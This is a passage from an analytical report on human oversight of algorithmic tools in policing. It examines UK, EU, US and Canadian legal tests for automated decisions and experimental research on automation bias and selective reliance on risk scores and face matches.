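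One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* front page blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

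Elish argues that designers and managers had shaped the choices open to the operators, and that the early coverage mostly overlooked this. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and the reporting on them, so it shows that blame can shift to operators in this way, but not how often it does. The same conditions exist in policing, though. If an officer has five seconds to respond to a face alert and the stop goes wrong, the officer is the most visible person involved, while the people who chose the alert threshold are not at the scene.

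Police could also shift blame the other way, onto the software. Sampson mentions a survey asking thousands of citizens whether they worry that police will blame AI when something goes wrong. An officer who ignores an obvious mismatch between two photographs should not escape responsibility because software suggested the name. It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they could have known and changed. This would mean disciplining the officer for not looking at the photographs, but questioning the chief if the force never gave the officer time to look.

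### The case against human discretion

The strongest reason to let software decide is that human discretion is often poor. Two officers may treat identical conduct differently, and Sampson notes that street searches, the subject of Scarman's inquiry, fall disproportionately on some racial groups. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that automation can reduce this sort of arbitrariness by applying rules consistently. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl went further in 1996, writing that using the less accurate of two methods of prediction is both irrational and unethical. Having a human and an equation work together doesn't remove the need to choose between them, because when their answers differ on whether to admit a student, for example, the college must follow one or the other.

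The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated the results of letting it decide. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In the simulation, these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

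The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so there is no outcome to check when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed. To address this, the researchers relied mainly on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some defendants similar to those stricter judges jailed, which gives an indication of how such defendants behave when released. This is still a simulation, and a court that adopted the algorithm might get different results. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as how serious a new crime would be.

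Even if the estimates are right, they don't transfer easily to policing. Bail suits an algorithm unusually well because the legal question is a narrow one about the future and courts record many of the outcomes. A patrol officer has to decide whether a suspect committed a burglary, and whether an arrest is necessary or a conversation would be enough. There is no comparable record of what would have happened if the officer had taken no action. Oswald also notes that the evidence for statistical prediction is strongest when the human and the algorithm have identical information, and officers often have more than the algorithm does.

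Officers may not use their extra information well. Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of the bail study, concluded that judges seem to treat noise as signal. An officer who reads guilt into a nervous manner may be making the same mistake. The case for automation is strong where a decision depends on one measurable prediction and experience shows that human review makes the decision worse. A government that accepts this case should change the law openly and say who will answer for errors. If a force automates the decision in practice but keeps an officer's signature on the form, it gives up her judgment and still leaves her to take the blame.

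For most police decisions, the same technology would be better used to check the officer's judgment. Sampson proposes that AI could assess the likely impact of what an officer plans to do and suggest alternatives, so that the officer can check whether the plan is proportionate. It could also warn a force about bias before the bias "hardens into culture". Sampson is a non-executive director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company, so he has a commercial interest in police and public acceptance of AI. But the bail study lends his proposal some support, because its researchers discovered the judges' reliance on noise by training an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour.

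A force could do something similar with its records of street searches. Software might find that one team records weaker grounds for searching young black men than for searching anyone else, and a supervisor could then read the records and question the officers. Officers would still decide whom to search. But the findings would depend on what officers had written down, and an officer who knows that software will be used to check her reasons may simply learn to write better ones. A model trained on past searches could also treat an old bias as normal, although Sampson calls the machine's assessment "objective". The supervisor would need to compare some of the records with body-camera footage before concluding that a team's searches were fair.

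## Solely automated, sole basis, meaningful involvement: the legal tests compared

Whether an arrest is lawful depends on what the officer knew. Separate laws regulate decisions according to how much of the decision a machine made, and their wording varies. Some apply only to *solely automated* decisions, in which no person is meaningfully involved. *Sole-basis* rules forbid police from acting on a machine's output without another ground. Other laws apply when the output is a main ground for the decision, and some apply whenever it assists the decision at all.

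These wordings can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose the face search in the burglary case returns the custody photograph of a man who lives two miles from the victim. The detective writes "face match, lives nearby" in the log, and a patrol arrests the man.

### The definition in UK law

UK police handle personal data for law enforcement under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that Part's rules on automated decisions with sections 50A to 50D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An officer who approves every output without looking is not meaningfully involved, so the decisions she approves still count as solely automated.

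The rules cover only a *significant* decision, meaning one that has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly serious adverse effect. An arrest qualifies. But if software closes the woman's burglary report, her legal rights may not change, in which case she would have to show that losing the investigation harmed her about as seriously as a legal effect would.

Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision depends on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict his behaviour or movements. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives a reason in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026): human reviewers often find profiling hard to explain or challenge. (The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026,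 but most of its guidance on this subject carries the old name.)

A reoffending score is clearly profiling. A face search arguably isn't, because it estimates a person's identity rather than their characteristics. This duty may therefore do little for people whom software misidentifies. The Act also sets no limit on the amount of profiling.

Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would probably not count as automated if someone could have rejected it, even if nobody ever uses that power. This test can also apply to police work. *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), the ICO's guide for law enforcement agencies, explains that police on joint operations with the intelligence services may work under those services'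 data rules if the arrangement is necessary for national security and the Home Secretary approves it.

### What makes involvement meaningful

The ICO's draft guidance covers the parallel rules for employers, banks and most other organisations. Its introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), refers police to separate guidance. But Parliament used the same words in both definitions, so the draft is the best indication of how the ICO would interpret the police definition.

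The draft sets five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take account of the data and factors behind the decision. An organisation must apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. It should also record what the reviewer did.

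The review must come before the decision takes effect. If a custody officer compares the two photographs only after the patrol has brought the man in, she is too late to be involved in the decision to arrest him. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO calls a later review on request *human intervention*. This is a remedy for a solely automated decision and doesn't change its classification. Designing a system doesn't count as involvement either, so a chief constable who approved the match threshold was not involved in the decision to arrest the man.

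Checking the output of every retrospective face search would be practical. At 25,000 searches a month, spending ten minutes on each would take about 50,000 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the 6 million hours that PoliceAI hopes to save. Saving hours elsewhere would not give officers more time to check live alerts, which they have only seconds to assess.

The criteria cover authority and information, two of the three parts of decision support. They don't require evidence of the third, that reviewers depart from wrong outputs.

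The ICO came closer to this third part in 2019, when it said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. The lack of demonstrated assessment matters because frequent agreement alone proves little, as with HART.

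A force may now have less evidence that an officer was meaningfully involved, because the 2025 Act removed the duty to log why staff looked at or disclosed personal data in automated systems. Such a log could at least have recorded why a detective opened the photographs.

The regulator also reads "decision" broadly, to include any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what people do or engage someone's rights. It excludes simply applying a rule that a human has already set, such as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card. By this reasoning, a number plate reader that looks for listed stolen cars mostly applies a rule. Face-search software, however, evaluates how alike two faces are, so its match might count as a decision before any officer acts on it.

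### Guidance for the police

The ICO's police page, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the repealed rules, though a notice says the guidance is under review. It states that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement and "unlikely to have many operational implications". That claim now needs fresh evidence, because it depends on forces classifying their tools correctly.

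In a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO considered updating the general guidance and leaving out the police. It rejected this option because significant risks in law enforcement would go unaddressed. It plans to consult selected organisations on the police guidance, whereas anyone could comment on the general guidance.

The ICO also rejected a more ambitious option, which was to describe degrees of human involvement at each stage of automation and say which were meaningful. That option included a wide review of technical measures, and the ICO judged it hard to deliver as a whole. Forces therefore have no official version of the scales that researchers use, and must work out for themselves whether choosing from a shortlist of ten faces counts as meaningful involvement.

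More authoritative guidance should follow. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* explains that regulations in effect since May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The regulations refer to the police rules as well as the general ones. Courts will have to take the code into account, but lawyers don't expect it to take effect before 2027. The ICO had promised its final general guidance for the summer of 2026, but its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

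### From a ban to safeguards

Under the repealed section 49, police could not take any significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. When the law did allow such a decision, section 50 required the force to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that wasn't solely automated. The force had another month to act on the request and report the result.

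The 2025 Act keeps a ban on solely automated decisions only where they are based at least partly on *sensitive processing*, which includes using biometric data to identify someone. Police may automate such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data it is based on, or if the law requires or authorises it. A wholly automated arrest on a face match would therefore still need legal authority. The ordinary power of arrest probably couldn't provide that authority because, under *O'Hara*, the constable must personally suspect the person being arrested.

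For other significant decisions, police no longer need specific authority to use automation. For example, a score calculated from previous arrests and missed appointments may involve no sensitive processing. If a force makes a significant decision on that score alone, the safeguards in section 50C require it to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The section does not set deadlines as the old rules did, but ministers can add detail by regulation.

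The policing exemption removes all four safeguards if a force needs it for one of five listed reasons. These include protecting public security and avoiding prejudice to the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

These reasons cover most police work, because they include preventing and detecting crime, although the UK government's summary of the 2025 Act calls them "limited". The real limit is that the exemption must be necessary. A force might reasonably avoid warning a suspected burglar that software has flagged him. But he then can't give his side, and the officer who reconsiders the case may see only the force's records. Reconsideration is also a poor remedy for a decision that takes effect immediately, because it can end a wrongful detention but not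 prevent it.

Section 50D lets a minister make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The regulations can also amend the definition, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. A minister could use this power to settle whether clicking "accept" counts as meaningful involvement.

The old law never defined "solely", so a force could argue that any human approval took a decision outside the ban on solely automated decisions. Parliament has now said explicitly that token approval is not enough, but it has also made solely automated decisions easier to take. The ICO's guide says forces may make significant automated decisions "in more circumstances" than before.

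### "Solely" in European law

Police in the European Union work under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which the UK's old section 49 followed. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise exceptions, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Neither the directive nor Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the equivalent rule for most other organisations, defines "solely". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes the decisions Article 22 restricts as those without meaningful human involvement.

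In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-634/21) in which a bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant might have no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would say that it had decided nothing.

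*SCHUFA* interpreted the GDPR, so it doesn't directly settle a police case under the directive. Its reasoning fits best where a central unit runs face searches and sends names to local patrols. If the patrols arrested almost everyone the unit named, the match could count as the decision, even if an officer completed the arrest form. The comparison is weaker if a detective runs the search herself and has other evidence. UK courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it.

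The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two more rules that use "solely". One, Article 5(1)(d), bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. A supplier might try to avoid the ban by adding one fact of another kind, but the exception for tools that support a human assessment requires that assessment to be already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A man's address is objective and verifiable, but living two miles from a burgled house doesn't link him directly to the burglary.

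Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded images for a face, has no such condition on the second ground. It forbids police to base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

Under Article 14, the people checking a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain alert to over-reliance and disregard its output. For identification at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats that requirement as disproportionate for police. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply to these police systems from 2 December 2027. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025.

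### Principal basis and assistance

A rule can also apply even when an AI output is not the only ground for a decision. The White House budget office issued such a rule for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It imposes extra duties, including testing and an impact assessment, where an AI output is a *principal basis* for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

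An agency can't escape these duties by adding a trivial second ground, because the output is still a principal basis. But somebody has to judge how much each ground counted, and a risk score that is one of eight entries on a form might not look like a principal basis, even if it is the only entry anybody reads. The memorandum binds the FBI, but not the city and county officers who make most American arrests.

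Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a wider scope. It covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment, so a department cannot avoid the directive by describing a system as assistance. This breadth means staff must assess many fairly harmless tools, although the directive imposes heavier duties on systems with greater impact. It governs administrative decisions by federal departments and would not ordinarily apply to a Canadian city officer making an arrest, so it is useful for policing mainly as a model for drafting rules.

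### One arrest under each test

The answers below come from applying each wording to the arrest recorded as "face match, lives nearby", ignoring which country the officer works in.

| Test | What decides the answer | Result for this arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Sole-basis rule, as in AI Act Article 26(10) | Whether there is any ground besides the output | Permitted on a literal reading, because the address is a second ground |
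| UK police, section 50A | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Depends on what the detective and the patrol assessed |
| UK intelligence services | Whether a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Not automated, because the detective could have rejected the match |
| EU directive, read with *SCHUFA* | Whether those who act draw strongly on the output | Possibly automated, if a match nearly always leads to arrest |
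| US principal-basis test | Whether the output is a principal basis | Covered, because the match did most of the work |
| Canadian directive's wording | Whether the system assists or replaces human judgment | Covered, however much the detective checked |

An example with invented numbers shows the weakness of the sole-basis rule. Suppose the match alone makes it 25 per cent likely that the man is the burglar, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that 80 per cent of burglars live within five miles of the houses they break into, as do 40 per cent of the innocent people in the custody database. Living nearby is then twice as common among burglars, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent, which still leaves the man more likely to be innocent than guilty.

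The remark about the address can add even less. If the force searched only photographs from the local custody suite, nearly every possible match would live nearby, so the address would barely change the odds. The log would still list two grounds, so a supervisor checking for a second entry would find one. A court could read the rule more strictly and disregard a ground that added almost nothing.

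Under section 50A, the test is whether the detective was meaningfully involved in the decision, however many grounds she had. She probably was if she compared the faces closely, knew how often the software was wrong and was ready to drop the lead, but probably wasn't if she only copied a name and looked up an address. The force might cite the address as proof that she considered something beyond the match. But if she would have sent the patrol even if the man had lived forty miles away, the address played no part in her decision.

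A patrol officer who receives only the log entry adds little to that review unless she questions the man before arresting him. Because arrest law requires so little of her, the arrest could still satisfy that law even though no one had meaningfully reviewed the match.

### The labelling loophole

If a UK force correctly classifies a tool as decision support, sections 50B and 50C don't apply, so the force has no duty under them to tell a suspect that software picked him out or to let him contest the decision. General data-protection duties remain, including the duty to keep data accurate. The force makes the initial classification itself, though, and a suspect can hardly dispute it if he doesn't know about the software.

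In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated recruitment, the ICO reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They believed a human was meaningfully involved because managers received scores for job candidates and selected people by hand. But the ICO's evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

In one ICO case study, a tool grades job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read everyone's answers and is trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager makes each one herself. A tool that supports her decisions about some candidates can therefore still be making the decisions about others.

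The ICO didn't apply this lesson consistently. In its impact assessment, it notes that only 1 per cent of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations call their systems "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support". It infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems retain some human involvement. But the recruitment findings show that an organisation can sincerely report human involvement where little exists. In another survey cited in the assessment, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and none measures police practice.

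The AI Act gives suppliers a similar opportunity. Article 6(3) lets some systems in sensitive fields avoid high-risk status if they don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. The supplier makes that assessment first, so it could say that a tool for judging the reliability of evidence only prepares material for an officer, even if officers rarely reread the evidence. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

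Calling a tool "support" doesn't by itself change its legal status under section 50A. The ICO can examine how people use the tool, as it did with employers. It has already audited facial recognition in five police forces, and its report, *Facial recognition in policing*, describes inconsistent data-protection compliance and warns that false matches can lead to wrongful arrests. To test whether the label is accurate, an auditor could sample arrests that followed a match and ask each detective what she compared, what else she knew and what would have made her reject the match.

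## How people use machine advice: over-reliance and selective reliance

A police force can meet all five of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement and still have officers who accept wrong matches. Researchers have mainly studied how often people catch a machine's mistakes by giving them its advice and seeing how they respond.

### Four ways a check can fail

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, someone follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. The detective in the burglary case would make one if she accepted a match with a man whose ears look nothing like the burglar's. In an *error of omission*, someone overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose software picks out the parts of the doorbell footage that show people, but skips a few dark seconds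 in which a second man waits at the gate. If the detective watches only the selected clips, she won't look for an accomplice.

*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it agrees with what one already believes. A detective who suspects a particular burglar may find a match to him convincing, but decide that the image is too blurred if the match is to somebody else.

The fourth failure is a gradual loss of skill. An officer who always starts from a shortlist gets little practice working without one, and may lose the skill she needs to notice that the shortlist is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a related worry about recruits at the Allegheny hotline who had never worked without a score. Researchers can't detect this kind of decline in a twenty-minute experiment.

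A remedy for over-reliance can make selective reliance worse. If a force warns its officers not to trust the software, they may act on wrong advice less often, but the warning also gives them a respectable reason to dismiss any result they dislike.

### Dutch officers and predicted escape routes

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports one of the few experiments with police officers. It surveyed 124 Dutch officers online, just under a third of those invited, about a routine task, closing off the area around a crime. Each officer read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations, and the officer then chose where to go.

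The researchers had first interviewed officers to learn which location would seem natural to them. People who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars by motorway, so a position near the motorway fitted the officers' professional judgment. In the survey, they randomly varied whether the system recommended this expected location or an unexpected one, and whether it gave a reason.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.25 for expected recommendations and 4.87 for unexpected ones, a statistically significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought, and are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

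The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Officers mostly trusted even the unexpected advice, which scored well above the midpoint of 4, only a little below the expected advice. The evidence about whether they followed the advice is even weaker, because the paper tests this only through its link with trust. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28 per cent, with a margin of error from under 1 per cent to 62 per cent. If only the gap in trust affected their choices, an officer with a 70 per cent chance of following the unexpected recommendation would have a 72 per cent chance of following the expected one. The real difference could be larger, since an officer may choose the motorway for reasons unrelated to her trust in the software.

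The experiment also didn't treat either location as the right answer, so it can't show whether officers reject wrong advice more often than right advice. The researchers left the group that received no recommendation out of the analysis, so there is no baseline for how far the advice changed officers' choices. Some of these officers may well have had automation bias.

Selten and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on both over-reliance and selective reliance. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines, though they could still defer too much to both. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction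 of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

That second result may depend on the circumstances. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They ran that study soon after a national scandal in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination over childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

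### When the tool only ever agrees

An officer who shows selective adherence can still pass the test that compares her overrides of wrong and right outputs. Suppose that in 100 cases with two options each, her own judgment is right 70 times, a tool is right 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she follows the tool only when it agrees with her, it never changes her decision, and she still gets 70 cases right.

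Her record would still look respectable. She would override 14 of the 20 wrong outputs (70 per cent) and 24 of the 80 right ones (30 per cent), a difference of 40 points, without checking anything. The tool neither replaces nor supports her decision, because she never considers its output.

The officer and the tool would agree in 62 of the 100 cases and be right in 56 of those, so their agreement is evidence that they are right, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. But a tool trained on past arrests may reflect the same assumptions the officer makes, and then the two will tend to be wrong together. Selten and colleagues point out that an officer is unlikely to correct a tool that shares her bias, and that a fair tool is unlikely to change her mind.

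### People who see a risk score

In the Dutch study, nobody could say which advice was wrong. Experiments on risk scores avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants who had been released before trial, and estimated how likely each was to be rearrested or fail to appear in court. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk model's estimate.

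The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of its error. An estimate of 50 per cent scores 0.75 whatever happens, while an estimate of 0 per cent scores 1 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0 if he doesn't. They also counted false positives, defendants who stayed out of trouble although a participant had placed them on the high-risk side of a 50 per cent threshold.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Model alone |
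|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped people, but they would have done even better by copying it. Over their 25 cases, 24 per cent of those who saw it were more accurate than the model, and 64 per cent were less accurate.

This result is less damning than it looks, because participants had almost no information that the model lacked. Their profiles contained the five facts the model used (age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates) plus race and gender. They couldn't telephone a relative or read the case notes, as the Allegheny workers could. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a supervisor who approves scores from a screen alone than about a detective who can go out and gather more information.

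Participants were also poor judges of how well they were doing. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. But they had a fair idea of how strongly it had influenced them. A force that surveys its officers should therefore put little weight on their claims to check outputs well, but their answers about how much they rely on a tool might be informative.

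Green and Chen measured that influence by comparing the two groups' estimates for the same defendant. If the average estimate is 30 per cent among people without the score and 42 per cent among people with it, and the model's estimate is 50 per cent, the score has moved people 12 of a possible 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the study was 0.61. When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

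Participants more readily accepted scores indicating higher risk when the defendant was black, although the model didn't use race. The difference was small, with these scores raising estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That gap was statistically significant when the researchers analysed every estimate separately, but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant.

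People who saw the score also set their own estimate above it more often for black defendants (30 per cent of the time) than for white ones (22 per cent). They were reacting to previous arrests and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants in the data and which the model had already counted. Once the researchers accounted for the defendants' records, race itself did not explain the difference. An officer makes the same mistake if she reads "high risk", sees a long list of arrests and treats the list as further evidence, because the software has already used those arrests to calculate the score.

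A score may also change what people care about. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on this research, adds that participants became more averse to risk when they saw a score. A number for the chance of reoffending draws attention to that danger, and usually no number is shown for the harm of jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

### Do explanations help?

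The most popular remedy is for the software to give reasons. In the cash machine scenario, the Dutch officers might read that the system chose the motorway because robbers often flee that way. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 of a point, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error extends to 0.40 of a point, about as large as the effect of the system agreeing with the officer, so the study was too small to show that explanations make no difference.

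Extra trust would be an improvement only if the advice deserved it. Selten and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations helped people spot a model's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the proper aim as reliance that avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

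By that standard, newer research with police participants is discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested a predictive policing tool on retired police officers and members of the public, with explanations in text, pictures or both. No version helped people to trust the tool appropriately. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust without leading to better decisions, which is worse than having no effect. Similarly, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw more detail accepted more advice but caught no more of the mistakes.

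One likely reason is that an explanation describes how the software reached its answer, and a wrong answer can have a sensible explanation. Robbers often flee by motorway, but these robbers may not have. To check, an officer needs corroboration, such as a witness who saw the car turn towards the town.

### Showing uncertainty, and deciding first

Another idea is to show people how uncertain the software's output is. A risk score already does this to some extent, since a score of 40 per cent means either outcome is possible. Yet the participants who saw such scores didn't rely on the model more when it was performing well. General statements of accuracy don't seem to help either. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* summarises research in which people relied on algorithms despite being told that their accuracy was low, and trusted supposedly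 accurate ones that gave them random information. A detective might find a specific warning more useful, such as one that the software often fails on images as dark as this one, but these experiments didn't test that.

A third approach changes the order of work, so that people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's output. In the same 2019 paper, Green and Chen compared this with several alternatives. They asked 1,156 people to assess defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants, with 40 cases each. Each person was randomly assigned one of six versions of the task.

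| Version of the task | Accuracy compared with having no score |
|---|---|
| No score | (baseline) |
| Score shown with the case | Better |
| Score already filled in as the answer, which people could change | Better |
| Own estimate first, then the score, then a second estimate | Better, and the best version in both tasks |
| Score with the main factors behind it | Better |
| Score, then the true outcome after each case | No reliable improvement |

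This supports asking officers to decide before they see the machine's advice. In a face search, the detective could write down the burglar's visible features before opening the candidate photographs, so that she compares each one with her own description instead of looking for any resemblance she can find.

Deciding first made people's estimates more accurate, but it didn't make them good at recognising a wrong score. In every version of the task, they judged their own accuracy and the model's badly, failed to adjust their reliance to the model's performance, and responded to it differently for black and white defendants. An officer who has written down an answer may also be reluctant to give it up, which would replace automation bias with selective adherence.

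Deciding first also takes time. Participants in that version made 80 estimates instead of 40. One extra minute for each retrospective face search in the UK would add up to about 5,000 hours a year, which is manageable, but an officer responding to a live alert doesn't have an extra minute.

### Training and accountability

The last version in the table was a simple form of training, in which people learned the true outcome immediately after each estimate. This didn't reliably help, perhaps because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a defendant with an estimated 20 per cent risk is arrested again, the estimate may still have been right. Teaching officers when a particular tool tends to fail might work better. The result suggests that officers won't learn to use a score just by using it, especially as they rarely find out what happened in a case, let alone straight away.

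The evidence on accountability is more indirect. In both experiments by Green and Chen, participants had an incentive to try because they could earn up to $2 extra for accurate estimates, roughly doubling their pay. But nobody in these experiments had to explain a decision to a sergeant, which is different from being paid for accuracy.

How much people rely on a tool probably depends on which decisions they have to explain. Green and Chen note that some American courts treat a risk tool's recommendation as the default and require judges to justify departing from it. Under such a rule, agreeing with the tool takes less work than disagreeing. A police force that wants careful checking would be unwise to copy this rule, because a tired officer with many cases left could save time by accepting every output. If officers also had to give a reason for accepting an output, agreeing would no longer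 be the quick option, though some officers would soon start using a stock phrase.

### From the laboratory to a control room

In a police control room, software might rank incoming reports by urgency while an operator decides which ones need an officer. The operator's work differs from an experiment in several ways. Some of these differences could increase reliance on the software compared with an experiment, while others could reduce it.

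A control-room operator will rarely see the software make a mistake. If it is wrong once in 100 reports and she handles 40 a shift, she will see an error about once every two and a half shifts. Participants in the used-car experiment saw errors far more often, because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation, and they recommend research on repeated use. The officers in their study were seeing an unfamiliar system for the first time, and might trust it more after a year in which it was nearly always right.

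The operator also works under pressure that a survey doesn't reproduce. The Dutch officers answered alone and online, while those in the field often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. A colleague might notice what the operator has missed, or each might assume the other has checked.

But she may catch more than the laypeople in the risk-score experiments did, because she can hear that a caller is whispering or remember that someone called from the same address an hour ago.

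An officer's employer can also affect how she uses a system's advice. Selten and colleagues cite research finding that Dutch and German police used similar predictive systems, but the Dutch treated theirs as a "helping hand" while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. An experiment in which everybody is equally free to disagree can't measure the effect of a manager who disapproves of disagreement.

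Laboratory tasks are still useful for comparing designs. Researchers assign people at random and know the right answers, so they can tell whether one version of a screen leads to better decisions than another, which is hard to learn from ordinary police records. A force could run such a test before buying a tool, but it shouldn't treat the results as a forecast of how many errors its staff will catch on a night shift.

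*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe is the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges in real criminal cases. A judge deciding whether to release people after arrest received scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases but not in the others. The researchers could then estimate how this advice affected the judge's decisions, separately for arrestees at different levels of risk.

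A control room could do the same with reports that don't involve immediate danger. It would show operators the software's ranking for half of the reports, then compare which callers got a visit in each half. This would measure how the ranking influences staff during a real shift. To learn whether the ranking improved their decisions, the force would also have to find out what happened to the callers it didn't visit, some of whom will not have rung again.

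## Facial recognition: when a lead is treated as an identification

Many police forces have a rule that a face match is only an *investigative lead*, meaning it can justify further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a search. The College of Policing takes this position in its guidance, according to *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), a blog post by a solicitor who sues the police. Officers have still arrested people on little more than a match, including in forces that had adopted the rule.

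### From a photograph to an arrest

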